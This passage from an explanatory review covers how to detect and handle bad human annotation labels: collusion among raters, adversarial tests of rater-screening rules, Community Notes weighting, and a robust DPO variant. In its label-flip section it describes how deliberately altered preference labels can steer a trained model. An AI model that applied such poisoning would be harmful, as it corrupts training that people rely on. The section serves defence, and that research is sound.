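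Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's original dialogue data without flipping any labels. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, though nobody knows the true figure. When they inspected the flagged pairs, they found many in which both replies answered a harmful request that a chatbot should refuse. These look more like comparisons with no right answer than like flipped labels. Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4, so the flags may be useful even if many of the labels weren't mistakes.

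A trained model is also a poor substitute for raters with different tastes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that DPO and similar methods assume a single preference model, although users' preferences differ. If most raters like detailed replies, the model will give a low p to the honest labels of those who prefer short ones.

The most serious problem is a bias that the model learns from the raters. Suppose the shorter reply is better in 300 of 1,000 comparisons, but the raters choose the longer one in 240 of those 300, as well as in the other 700. Length then predicts 94% of the labels. A model that relies on length will give p = 0.94 to the 940 choices of the longer reply, including all 240 mistakes, and p = 0.06 to the 60 correct choices of the shorter one. The formula gives an estimated error rate of 5.6%, but the true rate is 24%. The method would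 flag 55 labels, all of them correct. More labels from the same raters would only make the model more confident. Exposing this bias, like any shared error, requires gold items, including some in which the shorter reply is better.

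## Raters who coordinate or adapt to the checks

Raters who agree in advance on a false label make each other look correct, and if there are enough of them, the honest label becomes the outlier.

### Collusion in the four-rater table

When C and D both gave item 3 a 1 in the masking example, the test flagged D's label only narrowly, with a w of −4.00 against 3.74 for B's honest 5. Ordinary error could easily reverse this. If D had scored items 1 and 5 one point lower, B's label would have the largest |w|, at 3.49 against D's 3.23, and iterative removal would take out B's label and then A's. Both 1s would stay in the data, and the global statistic would drop to 4.35, far below its limit.

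If B also joins in, A's honest 4 has a w of 4.78. Its estimated error is 3.1 points, so the fit implies that A should have given about 0.9, which is below the bottom of the scale.

| Raters who give item 3 a 1 | Global statistic | Labels removed | Global statistic afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 35.6 | D's | 4.8 |
| C and D | 36.8 | D's, then C's | 4.65 |
| B, C and D | 28.8 | A's | 6.0 |

The table passes the global test after the removals in all three cases, including the one where the test removed the item's only honest label.

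Agreement shows which raters are in the majority, but the majority may be wrong. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, explain why no method can identify the honest raters from the labels alone if they may be a minority. A dishonest group could copy the honest raters' whole pattern of scores but apply it to a shuffled list of items. The two groups would then be equally consistent, and more labels from either would not help. An analyst would need ratings from outside both groups to choose between them.

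### Screening rules under attack

Researchers who study image quality usually screen whole raters, and they often test their screening rules by adding simulated raters who click at random. A rule can do well on that test and still fail against raters who adapt to it. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (Saupe, 2025) simulated 30 honest raters scoring 20 images from 1 to 5, with biases and error sizes taken from a real study. It then added five hostile raters and searched for the scores that would push each rule's results furthest from the truth, repeating this for 250 simulated datasets.

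Six of the rules remove raters. The first three come from standards of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

- The kurtosis rule in BT.500 counts how often a rater scores far above or far below the mean, and removes the rater if both the total and the balance between the two counts exceed set limits.
- The correlation rule in BT.500 removes raters whose scores correlate poorly with the mean scores, with a limit that depends on the whole group's correlations.
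- The P.910 rule removes the rater with the lowest correlation, recalculates the means, and repeats until every remaining rater has a correlation of at least 0.75.
- The entropy rule removes a preset number of raters, chosen so that the remaining scores for each image are as concentrated as possible.
- The z-score rule removes raters whose scores are on average more than one standard deviation from the image means.
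- The likelihood rule repeatedly removes the rater whose scores are least probable given how often the remaining raters used each score.

The other four rules keep every rater but give some scores less weight. SUREAL, Li and colleagues' model for video ratings, gives inconsistent raters less weight. ZREC does something similar with standardised scores. ESQR gives less weight to scores that few raters chose for an image, and RMLE adds a penalty to a statistical model to limit the effect of outlying scores.

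The errors below are root-mean-square differences, in points, between estimated and true quality. With no hostile raters and no screening, the error was 0.115.

| Rule | Error with five random clickers | Error with five worst-case raters | Honest raters removed | Hostile raters missed (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Not reported | 0.206 | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Z-score | Not reported | 0.212 | 5.1% | 48.2% |
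| Likelihood | Not reported | 0.217 | 8.5% | 49.8% |
| ESQR | 0.149 | 0.292 | – | – |
| ZREC | 0.123 | 0.350 | – | – |
| SUREAL | 0.124 | 0.351 | – | – |
| No screening | Not reported | 0.372 | 0% | 100% |
| Kurtosis (BT.500) | 0.143 | 0.373 | 2.2% | 100% |
| Correlation (BT.500) | 0.129 | 0.432 | 23.0% | 97.3% |
| P.910 | 0.287 | 1.582 | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| RMLE | 0.151 | Not tested | – | – |

In the worst case, none of the three ITU rules did better than no screening. The kurtosis rule missed every hostile rater. The correlation rule missed nearly all of them and removed almost a quarter of the honest ones.

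The P.910 rule increased the hostile raters' influence. Five raters out of 35 have one-seventh of the weight in a plain average, so they can shift it by at most 0.57 points on a five-point scale. But the rule removed so many honest raters that, on average, 77% of those left were hostile. Saupe notes that the standard recommends the 0.75 limit for entertainment video, and that a lower limit might work better for images.

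Earlier studies often judged a rule by how little its results changed when bad raters joined, but this measure can lead a project to choose the least accurate rule. Of the seven rules tested against random clickers, the P.910 rule had the smallest change, only 0.018 points, but the largest error. It rejected so many honest raters that its estimates were already poor before the clickers joined.

The entropy rule performed best, but Saupe had supplied the number of hostile raters, so it always removed five people, on average 3.5 hostile raters and 1.5 honest ones. People running a real project would have to guess that number. The z-score rule did almost as well without it, although Saupe, who proposed both the z-score and likelihood rules, did not systematically tune their limits. Even with these three rules, errors were nearly twice as large as with no attack.

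Weighting raters can fail badly too. In a second experiment, which used continuous scores, SUREAL gave the five hostile raters an average of 98% of the total weight. In 245 of the 250 datasets, one hostile rater received all of it. SUREAL gives more weight to consistent raters, and its calculation can settle on a solution in which one rater appears to make no errors. That rater's scores then determine the estimates, whatever the other 34 raters answered. A simpler scheme that weights raters by their average distance from the image means had an error of 0.265, compared with 0.367 without screening.

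The true worst case may be worse than these figures, because Saupe's search was not guaranteed to find the most damaging scores. He also used only one source dataset and one number of hostile raters, so the ranking could change in other settings.

### A few trusted ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a project can get good results even if most of its raters are dishonest, provided someone trustworthy rates a few of the items. In their setting, a manager wants to pick the best items, for example the top tenth, from a large collection. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The others may collude and may know every rating given so far.

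The method assumes that reliable raters roughly agree on the order of the items, so they should form one large group with similar rankings. If a fraction α of raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. For instance, if a quarter of raters are reliable, the manager has at most four groups to consider and can choose the one that best matches the trusted ratings.

Two raters in a large project may have no items in common, so the method can't find these groups by comparing raters directly. Instead, it estimates which items each rater would place at the top, and constrains the estimates so that many raters have similar lists. It limits every rater to the same number of top items, so nobody gains influence by praising more items than others.

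If β is the share of items the manager wants to select, the method finds a set whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set, with 99% probability. Quality here runs from 0 to 1. The required numbers of ratings are proportional to

1/(βα³ε⁴) for each rater, and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) for the manager.

When there are as many raters as items, neither number grows with the size of the project, but both can be very large. For β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 800,000 ratings per rater and about 5,300 for the manager, before multiplying by unspecified constants. According to the paper, the number per rater is probably higher than necessary, whereas the manager's share is close to the minimum. The theorem shows that a small amount of trusted rating can be enough in principle, but it is not a practical guide to how many ratings to buy.

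The guarantee also depends on how the project collects the ratings. The project must assign items at random, and the manager should rate items after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's answers. The guarantee also assumes that reliable raters err independently, which would be false if they consulted the same chatbot.

Since ε is an average over the selected set, the theorem gives little protection to any one item. One worthless item among 1,000 selected lowers the average by at most 0.001. Raters could therefore promote a single item without violating the guarantee.

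### Agreement between pairs of raters

Colluding raters are easier to spot when they have many items in common. Suppose raters answer yes/no questions and err independently, with accuracies p_i. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong. If s_i = 2p_i − 1, then

2 × (agreement rate of i and j) − 1 = s_i × s_j.

Three raters who agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, pair by pair, give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The only positive values of s that fit are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Three raters have as many agreement rates as unknown accuracies, so no rates are left over to check the estimates. Ten raters have 45 agreement rates and ten unknowns, and the 35 surplus rates reveal pairs that agree more often than their accuracies predict.

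In the constructed example below, two raters have 200 comparisons in common. Enough other raters have labelled each one to settle the consensus, which counts as the right answer. The two raters give the same answer against the consensus on some share of these comparisons. On the rest, they answer independently and are each right 80% of the time.

| Shared answers against the consensus | Measured accuracy of each | Agreement expected if independent | Actual agreement | Excess in standard errors |
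|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 63.5% | 69.6% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 72% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 64% | 53.9% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| 30% | 56% | 50.7% | 77.6% | 7.6 |

A project with 60 raters has 1,770 pairs to test, so a Bonferroni limit that keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% is about four standard errors. The check would usually catch a pair who collude on 20% of comparisons and miss a pair who collude on 5%.

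The calculation gives the same result whether the two raters planned their answers or both honestly prefer short replies in comparisons where most raters prefer long ones. Excess agreement therefore casts suspicion on honest raters when a minority shares a view that affects many items and the model allows only one right answer. The analyst can look for something that explains the shared answers, such as length, but raters who had agreed to favour short replies would leave the same pattern. Raters who unintentionally make the same errors, for example because they use the same AI tool, also show excess agreement.

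An analyst can limit how much unusual agreement rates affect everyone else's estimated accuracy without accusing particular pairs. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) arranges the products s_i × s_j in a table and repeatedly estimates each rater's accuracy score s. A rater's agreement rate with another rater, combined with the current estimate of the other rater's s, implies a value for the first rater's s. The method discards up to F of the highest and up to F of the lowest implied values and averages the rest, so a few colluders can't pull the estimate far.

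When honest raters follow a simple Dawid–Skene model with one accuracy per rater, and each rater is compared with at most F hostile ones, the method provably recovers the honest raters' accuracies if and only if the network of comparisons is (2F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of raters, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more connections outside it. A cluster of raters who mostly share items with each other would fail this condition. The proof also treats honest agreement rates as exact, so in practice each pair needs many shared items.

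If the project chooses the pairs at random, the theorem allows about 1/(2 log log n) of the n raters to be hostile, where log is the natural logarithm. This share shrinks towards zero as n grows, but so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion raters.

Ma and Olshevsky tested the method on 17 public datasets after adding corrupted raters to them. It had the lowest error on all but one, where the ordinary raters weren't reliable enough. On several of the larger datasets, it still worked when about half the raters were corrupted. Without the added corrupted raters, other methods were sometimes better, so a project that isn't under attack may lose some accuracy by using this one.

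Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, try to identify the hostile group directly. Their method allows each honest rater a full confusion matrix. With K categories, the honest raters' agreement rates then follow a pattern that at most K² numbers per rater can describe, however many raters there are. The method uses subspace clustering to look for two groups of raters that follow different patterns. It needs more than K² honest raters, so at least 5 for yes/no questions, 10 for three categories and 26 for five.

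To tell which group from the clustering is honest, the analyst needs either one trusted rater, whose group counts as honest, or the assumption that most raters are honest. In tests on real datasets, one trusted rater kept accuracy high even when more than half the raters were hostile. The method also assumes that hostile raters can't see the honest raters' answers, a stronger assumption than Steinhardt and colleagues make.

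In simulations with 60 raters, 5,000 items and three categories, the method found almost all colluders who gave the same wrong answer on some items and the correct answer on the rest. Colluders who made ordinary mistakes on the remaining items were harder to find. If they falsified only a small share of items, the method put everyone in one group and detected no attack. Traganitis and Giannakis leave theoretical analysis to future work, so these detection rates are not guaranteed.

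They combine the suspect group's labels into a single label per item and treat it as one more rater, which reduces the harm of a wrong accusation. If the group is honest, it still has a vote, but 20 people with an unusual view would count as one rater.

### Separating shared views from quality

A model can also include shared views explicitly, so that like-minded raters don't look like colluders. Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X, does this for political opinion. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Its standard model is

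rating = overall level + rater bias + note quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant) + error.

The model uses the ratings to estimate each rater's viewpoint and each note's slant as positions on a single scale. If a note appeals only to raters at one end, the model attributes their approval to the note's slant. A note needs support from both ends to get a high estimate of its quality.

After this adjustment, the standard model gives every rater equal influence on quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) show in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that giving more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well favours partisans. A rater who always votes along political lines is very predictable, and so is one who rates every note helpful. SUREAL failed in the image experiment for a similar reason, because it also treated consistency as a sign of reliability.

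Goyal and colleagues instead multiply note quality by a number ρ for each rater, which measures how strongly that person's ratings follow quality once the model has removed bias and viewpoint. If d is a rating after those removals, the estimated quality of a note is approximately

(sum of ρ × d) / (sum of ρ² + a small constant).

A rater with ρ near zero has almost no influence. New raters start with ρ near 1, which is every rater's value in the standard model. In 45 million ratings by about 412,000 raters from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, most raters' ρ stayed close to 1, but the lowest 1% had less than half the usual influence.

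To test resistance to coordination, the researchers used these real ratings to simulate 100 groups of like-minded raters, each trying to suppress well-rated notes from the other side. The table gives the average squared shift in the quality of the targeted notes, in standardised units.

| Raters per group | Standard model | With ρ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
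| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring makes the improvement look larger than it is. With groups of 80, the new model reduced the typical shift from about 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations, or by 17%, so it weakens a coordinated attack but doesn't stop it.

It was much better at recognising raters who are unhelpful all the time. When the researchers replaced some raters' votes with purely political, random or always-positive ones, a corrupted rater had a lower ρ than an honest one about 96% of the time. A rater who is honest on most notes and dishonest on a few is harder to recognise, because ρ depends on the rater's whole history. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build a good reputation and then exploit it, and that a coordinated group could shift the quality estimates the model uses to judge everyone. They don't claim that the method removes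 the incentive to manipulate ratings.

A similar model could separate a taste for long replies from a judgement of which reply is better, but it would need far more labels than preference datasets usually have. The notes in the main efficiency test had at least 200 ratings each. Estimates of ρ are also unreliable for occasional raters. When the researchers split each rater's history in half, simple estimates from the two halves had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

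The model can also only account for disagreement that follows the viewpoint it estimates. If honest raters share an unusual standard unrelated to politics, their ratings may look like noise and their ρ may fall. According to the paper, an expert who notices a flaw before others will regain influence once later ratings confirm it, but this doesn't help if the majority never changes its mind.

### Training that tolerates altered labels

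People who deliberately alter preference labels can steer a model trained on those labels towards outputs they choose. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to limit how far any set of up to K flipped labels can move the result, without trying to identify the flipped labels.

The analysis covers log-linear models, which score a reply by adding up fixed numerical features with adjustable weights. Each comparison contributes to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. In these models, flipping a label changes its comparison's contribution by a constant amount proportional to the difference between the two replies' features. The size of this change, here called the impact, is the same whichever reply the label favours. The defender can therefore calculate it before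 training, even from a dataset with altered labels.

The basic method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the largest impact, whether or not their labels look suspicious. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. For Trim-K, the trained weights are never further than Δ/μ from those that ordinary DPO would have reached at the same step with the full set of unaltered labels. Here μ measures how strongly the training objective pulls the weights towards its optimum, and

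Δ = (change caused by removing comparisons) + Kδ / (N − K),

where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest impact among those that remain. The second term limits what the surviving flips can do.

This bound holds whichever K or fewer labels are flipped, even if the person flipping them knows the method. The defender has to guess the number of flipped labels and set K at least that high. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method throws away more good data. The proof also assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region during training.

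The guarantee does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without any defence, K flips can change the gradient by at most the sum of the K largest impacts divided by N. The upper limit on Δ that the defender can calculate is always larger, because it contains this sum plus other positive terms. Trimming gives a tighter limit on the gradient only if removing the comparisons would hardly affect training on unaltered labels, and the defender can't measure that without those labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rank the methods.

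The case for trimming therefore depends on experiments. The researchers flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 training comparisons, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are. They then measured the KL divergence between each trained model's choice probabilities and those of a model trained on the original labels, which is zero when the two are identical. When the flipped comparisons were those with the largest impact, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.064 for the softer version.

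The researchers compared versions of the methods that also penalise large changes to the weights, using label flips aimed at a particular outcome. Trim-K had a divergence of 0.118 and DPO with the same penalty had 0.130, so most of the attack's effect remained. On three datasets, the penalised trimming methods did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped. With fewer flips, the data lost to trimming and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

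All of these figures come from log-linear models with 384 fixed text features. A language model's features change as it trains, so the impact of a flip is no longer constant and the proof does not apply. For models whose features change, the paper reports only preliminary experiments with small networks.

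## Deciding what to do with a flagged label

A flag means that a label is unusual under the model. Someone still has to decide whether to correct, discard or keep it, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Rejection as insurance

In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) compares a rule for rejecting measurements to fire insurance. The premium is the accuracy lost when all the data are sound, because the rule will sometimes discard a good measurement. The protection is the accuracy gained when a measurement is badly wrong. Whether the rule is worth using also depends on how often measurements are badly wrong.

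Anscombe expresses the premium as the percentage increase in the variance of the estimates. If every label has the same redundancy number r, it is approximately

(2tφ(t) + α) / r,

where t is the limit on |w|, φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and α is the false-alarm rate per label. For the worked example of four raters and five items, with r = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives these premiums:

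| Limit on \|w\| | Premium | Two-point error exceeds the limit | Three-point error exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 47% | 87% | 99.6% |
| 2.58 | 14% | 70% | 98% |
| 3.02 | 4.6% | 53% | 95% |
| 3.29 | 2.1% | 42% | 91% |

The formula is least accurate for the lowest limit, but the pattern is clear. A limit of 1.96 discards only about 5% of sound labels but increases variance by far more than 5%, because it discards the extreme labels, whose removal moves the estimates most.

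An analyst can work out how common errors must be for a flagging rule to reduce the average squared error across all items. Suppose five raters with known biases score each item, again with σ = 0.5. A three-point error in one label raises the expected squared error of the item's mean from 0.05 to 0.41. A rule with a limit of 3.29 brings it back down to about 0.06, and adds only 0.0008 to the expected squared error of each clean item. The rule therefore reduces the average if more than about one item in 440 contains such an error. With a limit of 1.96, the threshold is one in 21.

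This reasoning gives a different limit than the Bonferroni equation does. Anscombe finds that the rejection rate should depend on r but not otherwise on the size of the dataset. Even in a large dataset, the few sound labels that a limit of 3.29 discards hardly affect the averages. The stricter Bonferroni limit makes more sense when a false alarm harms a particular person, such as a rater who could lose pay. Anscombe also suspects that rules with an estimated σ give little protection when the estimate has fewer than about 30 degrees of freedom.

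The premium assumes that sound labels scatter normally around one true value. In the earlier example of raters who value either thoroughness or brevity, removing the honest 2s raises the mean from 4.1 to 5, a bias that more labels won't reduce. Anscombe accepts that an analyst might leave such values out of a least-squares fit, but says the report should still mention them. The astronomer Bessel went further in 1838 and refused to reject any measurement merely for having a large residual.

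### Asking raters for their reasons

Anscombe would check or repeat a suspicious reading, where possible, before rejecting it. A team can similarly ask a rater why they chose a flagged label. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a procedure for separating errors from label variation.

Four raters labelled 500 items for natural language inference, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each rater saw all the labels and reasons for every item, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

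In one item, the first statement is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One rater labeled this a contradiction and gave a reason, but withdrew both on seeing them again. Two of the other three raters accepted the reason. The label is an error by the study's definition, but a vote among the other raters would have kept it.

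The raters had given the 500 items 878 different labels, counting each label once per item, and they withdrew 129 of these (15%). Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the original disagreement was label variation.

The review took each rater about 15 hours, on top of 26 hours for the original labels. That is about 28 minutes for every error found. The method also depends on honest raters, since an adversarial rater would approve the false label again.

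Later research has tried to automate the review. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four open language models write reasons for the possible labels and then score how well each reason supported its label. They ranked the human labels by these scores and compared the ranking with the errors the raters had admitted.

| Method | Real errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% |
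| Datamaps, which tracks how a model learns each label | 23.7% |
| Language models, worst of 12 set-ups | 12% |
| Language models, best of 12 set-ups | 31% |

Even with the best set-up, raters stood by 69 of the 100 flagged labels. A ranking like this can help a team decide which labels to review first, but it is too inaccurate to use for deleting labels automatically. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

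Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict how 100 crowd workers would split their labels on other items. Removing the errors that raters had admitted made the predictions worse for both models they tried. Removing the errors found by language models improved a measure of label accuracy, but it brought the predicted proportions closer to the crowd's in only one of 24 tests. This may be partly because the training data gave equal weight to every label an item had received, so deleting one of two labels cut its share from 50% to zero. The crowd's answers also contain mistakes, so matching them doesn't prove that the data is better.

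Other work with the same dataset doesn't remove anything. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) models each rater's labels and reasons separately. Chew and colleagues use the two rounds to estimate how much disagreement comes from difficult items and how much from stable differences between raters.

### What spam filters remove

Reviewing reasons is slow, so many projects filter whole raters by their answers. For *Balancing Quality and Variation*, researchers tested how well this works when the disagreement is worth keeping. They needed datasets that still contained the labels of known spammers, and found two:

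- DICES-350 has 350 items that 123 raters judged for harmful language on a three-point scale. The original project had identified 19 raters as spammers.
- A survey of workers on the platform Mechanical Turk has 16 questions about their experiences, which 207 people answered on a seven-point scale. The original project had identified 40 as spammers.

The researchers ranked the raters with three filters and removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked. MACE estimates how often a rater gives the true answer instead of spamming. CrowdTruth scores a rater's agreement with others, but gives less weight to disagreement on ambiguous items. The third filter averages Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, over all pairs that include the rater. For comparison, the researchers also removed raters at random.

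All three filters reduced the entropy of the labels, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible answers. The other effects differed:

| Filter | Standard deviation of the labels | Simulated raters who click at random | Simulated raters who always give the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Fell on the survey only | Detected well | Found all on DICES, failed on the survey |
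| CrowdTruth | Fell on both datasets | Detected well | Failed on both |
| Cohen's kappa | Fell on the survey only | Detected well | Failed on both |

The real spammers were harder to find than the random clickers. Most had answer patterns like those of honest raters, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Like the limits in the Reddit study, a filter based on agreement passes these raters if their answer is common, and is more likely to remove honest raters who often disagree with the majority.

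A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey workers correctly, because that many were honest. Another filter can improve on this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no filter improved on it, so at least half of those removed were honest at every cut-off. On DICES, MACE and Cohen's kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They did best when they removed 2% to 4%, which is only two to five people in a group with 19 spammers.

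Removing more raters eventually moved each item's average label further from the average among honest raters. On the survey, this gap changed little until removals reached about 5%, and the researchers recommend staying below that. The 5% figure is a rough guide, because they had only two datasets and the original projects may have misclassified some raters.

Leaving bad labels in misrepresents people too. Suppose only 2% of careful raters would answer yes to a question, but 15% of all raters click at random. Then 9.2% of the answers will be yes, and about four-fifths of those will come from random clickers. If that 15% always answer no instead, and 40% of careful raters would answer yes, only 34% of the answers will be yes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues similarly argue that respecting legitimate differences is no reason to ignore errors, since errors are often hidden among them.

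### What the labels are for

Whether a team should overrule a dissenting label depends on why it asked for the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

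The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column applies the distinction to a flagged label.

| Role of the rater | Example | Response to a dissenting label |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Ask the designers, and overrule the rater if they disagree |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Check a reliable source, even if most raters agree |
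| Evidence about a community's views | Are offensive words from popular songs offensive to repeat? | Keep the label and record the share who hold that view |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a position on a disputed election? | Count it as a vote, even if it loses |

Coyne considers agreement between raters a suitable check for extension and for evidence about facts, but not for the other two uses. OpenAI's InstructGPT project is an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That rule would defeat the purpose of a project meant to find out what the public thinks. A company that removed dissenters and called the result public input would also be hiding its own responsibility for the outcome.

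Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions, and most crowdsourced datasets meet neither condition. Even where raters do have authority, removing someone who clicked at random doesn't exclude any of the public's views, because that person expressed none. The evidence of random clicking has to come from something other than disagreement with other raters.

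Unclear instructions can make a flag impossible to interpret. A rater asked whether a reply is "harmless" could apply company policy, personal judgement or community standards, so two careful raters may disagree because they answered different questions. Coyne recommends separating qualities such as accuracy, offensiveness and style, and treating the labels for each according to their purpose. This would cost more, and it does not settle how to combine the results when they conflict.

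### Comparing the responses

When a question has a right answer, collecting more labels is often the simplest response. Suppose each rater independently gets a yes/no question wrong 20% of the time. A majority of three is then wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five 5.8%. A team can reach the 5.8% error rate without collecting five labels for every item, because two more labels can't change the majority when the first three agree. The first three split on 48% of items, so collecting two more only for those items averages 3.96 labels per item.

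More labels make the majority vote more likely to be wrong if most raters share a mistake. If 60% of raters misread an item, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time with three labels and 68% with five.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, measured how many repeat labels a project could do without. A professional platform had 94 workers answer simple questions about objects in street images, such as whether a figure was a human or a picture on a poster. Each question received 5 to 12 labels, over a million in total, and 4.2% of the labels disagreed with the majority. The researchers then simulated a policy that predicts which planned labels will disagree and cancels them. The policy cancelled a label only if the question already had at least three labels and fewer than 20% of those were in the minority.

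With hourly updates to the prediction model, the policy cancelled 35% of the labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority answers. At 0.9 seconds per label, this saved about 92 hours of work. Cancelling the same share of labels at random preserved fewer of the majority answers. The cuts affected workers unevenly. Of the 87 workers, 9 lost more than half their assignments and 19 lost none.

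The comparison was with the original majority vote, so it shows only that the vote could be reproduced without the cancelled labels. The vote itself may have been wrong. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a disagreeing label can contain useful information. In a survey of opinions, cancelling the labels most likely to disagree would make the raters look more united than they are. It would also remove some of the redundancy that the outlier tests rely on.

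The other responses have costs of their own:

| Response | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the item | Usually two more labels | The new raters share the mistake |
| Ask the rater | One repeat, or several minutes if reasons are needed | The rater defends a mistake or gives in to the majority |
| Give the label less weight | No new labels | A bad label still shifts the result, and a consistent spammer may gain weight |
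| Remove the label | One label and one unit of redundancy | An honest minority view disappears |
| Remove the rater | All of that rater's sound labels | The project loses a dissenter and keeps the spammers |
| Keep the whole distribution | Several labels per item, and training that can use proportions | Errors count as opinions |

One bad label is a poor reason to remove a rater. In the worked example, item 3 has an estimated quality of 3.50 with D's label of 1 included and 4.40 without it. Removing D altogether gives a similar estimate, 4.33, but also discards four sound labels and increases the variance of the estimates for the other items by a third.

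Removing raters can also change a dataset's results, as it did for nearly a fifth of the majority harm labels in PluriHarms. Keeping the whole distribution of labels avoids this, but only makes sense after the team has dealt with careless answers. For questions of fact, the team still needs to find the correct answer, even if it keeps the distribution.

### A working procedure

A team could handle flags in this order:

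1. Before collecting labels, write down what each question is for, choose the limit for the test, and decide who will review the flags.
2. Save an untouched copy of the data. Run the tests and look for flags that cluster. Several on one item suggest ambiguity, and several from one rater call for a check of that rater's other labels.
3. Show the rater the item again with the earlier answer hidden, and ask for a reason. Mix in some unflagged items so that the rater can't tell which answers are under suspicion.
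4. Correct a slip if the rater confirms it. For a question of fact, check the answer against a reliable source. For a question of opinion, keep a label that the rater repeats and can explain.
5. If the rater is unavailable or the reason is unclear, get two more labels from people who have not seen the earlier ones. Use them to settle questions of fact, or to learn how common the unusual view is.
6. Remove a rater only with evidence beyond disagreement, such as failed attention checks or impossibly fast answers. If removals approach 5% of raters, review the rule before going further.
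7. Audit a random sample of unflagged labels in the same way.
8. Record every correction and removal, and report the main results with and without them.

Only the audit can show how many errors the tests missed. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen unflagged labels, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate among unflagged labels is below 1%. If they find six, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Among 10,000 unflagged labels, that is between 70 and 430 missed errors. The reviewers should not know which labels the test flagged, and they need outside information to catch mistakes the annotators share.

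The record should include the original label, the test result, the reason for the decision and the name of the person who made it. With this record, someone else can reverse a mistaken removal and test new filters on real spammers. Of the 22 datasets considered for the spam-filtering study, only two were usable. Many of the others had no spammers identified, and several that did were no longer available with the spammers' labels.
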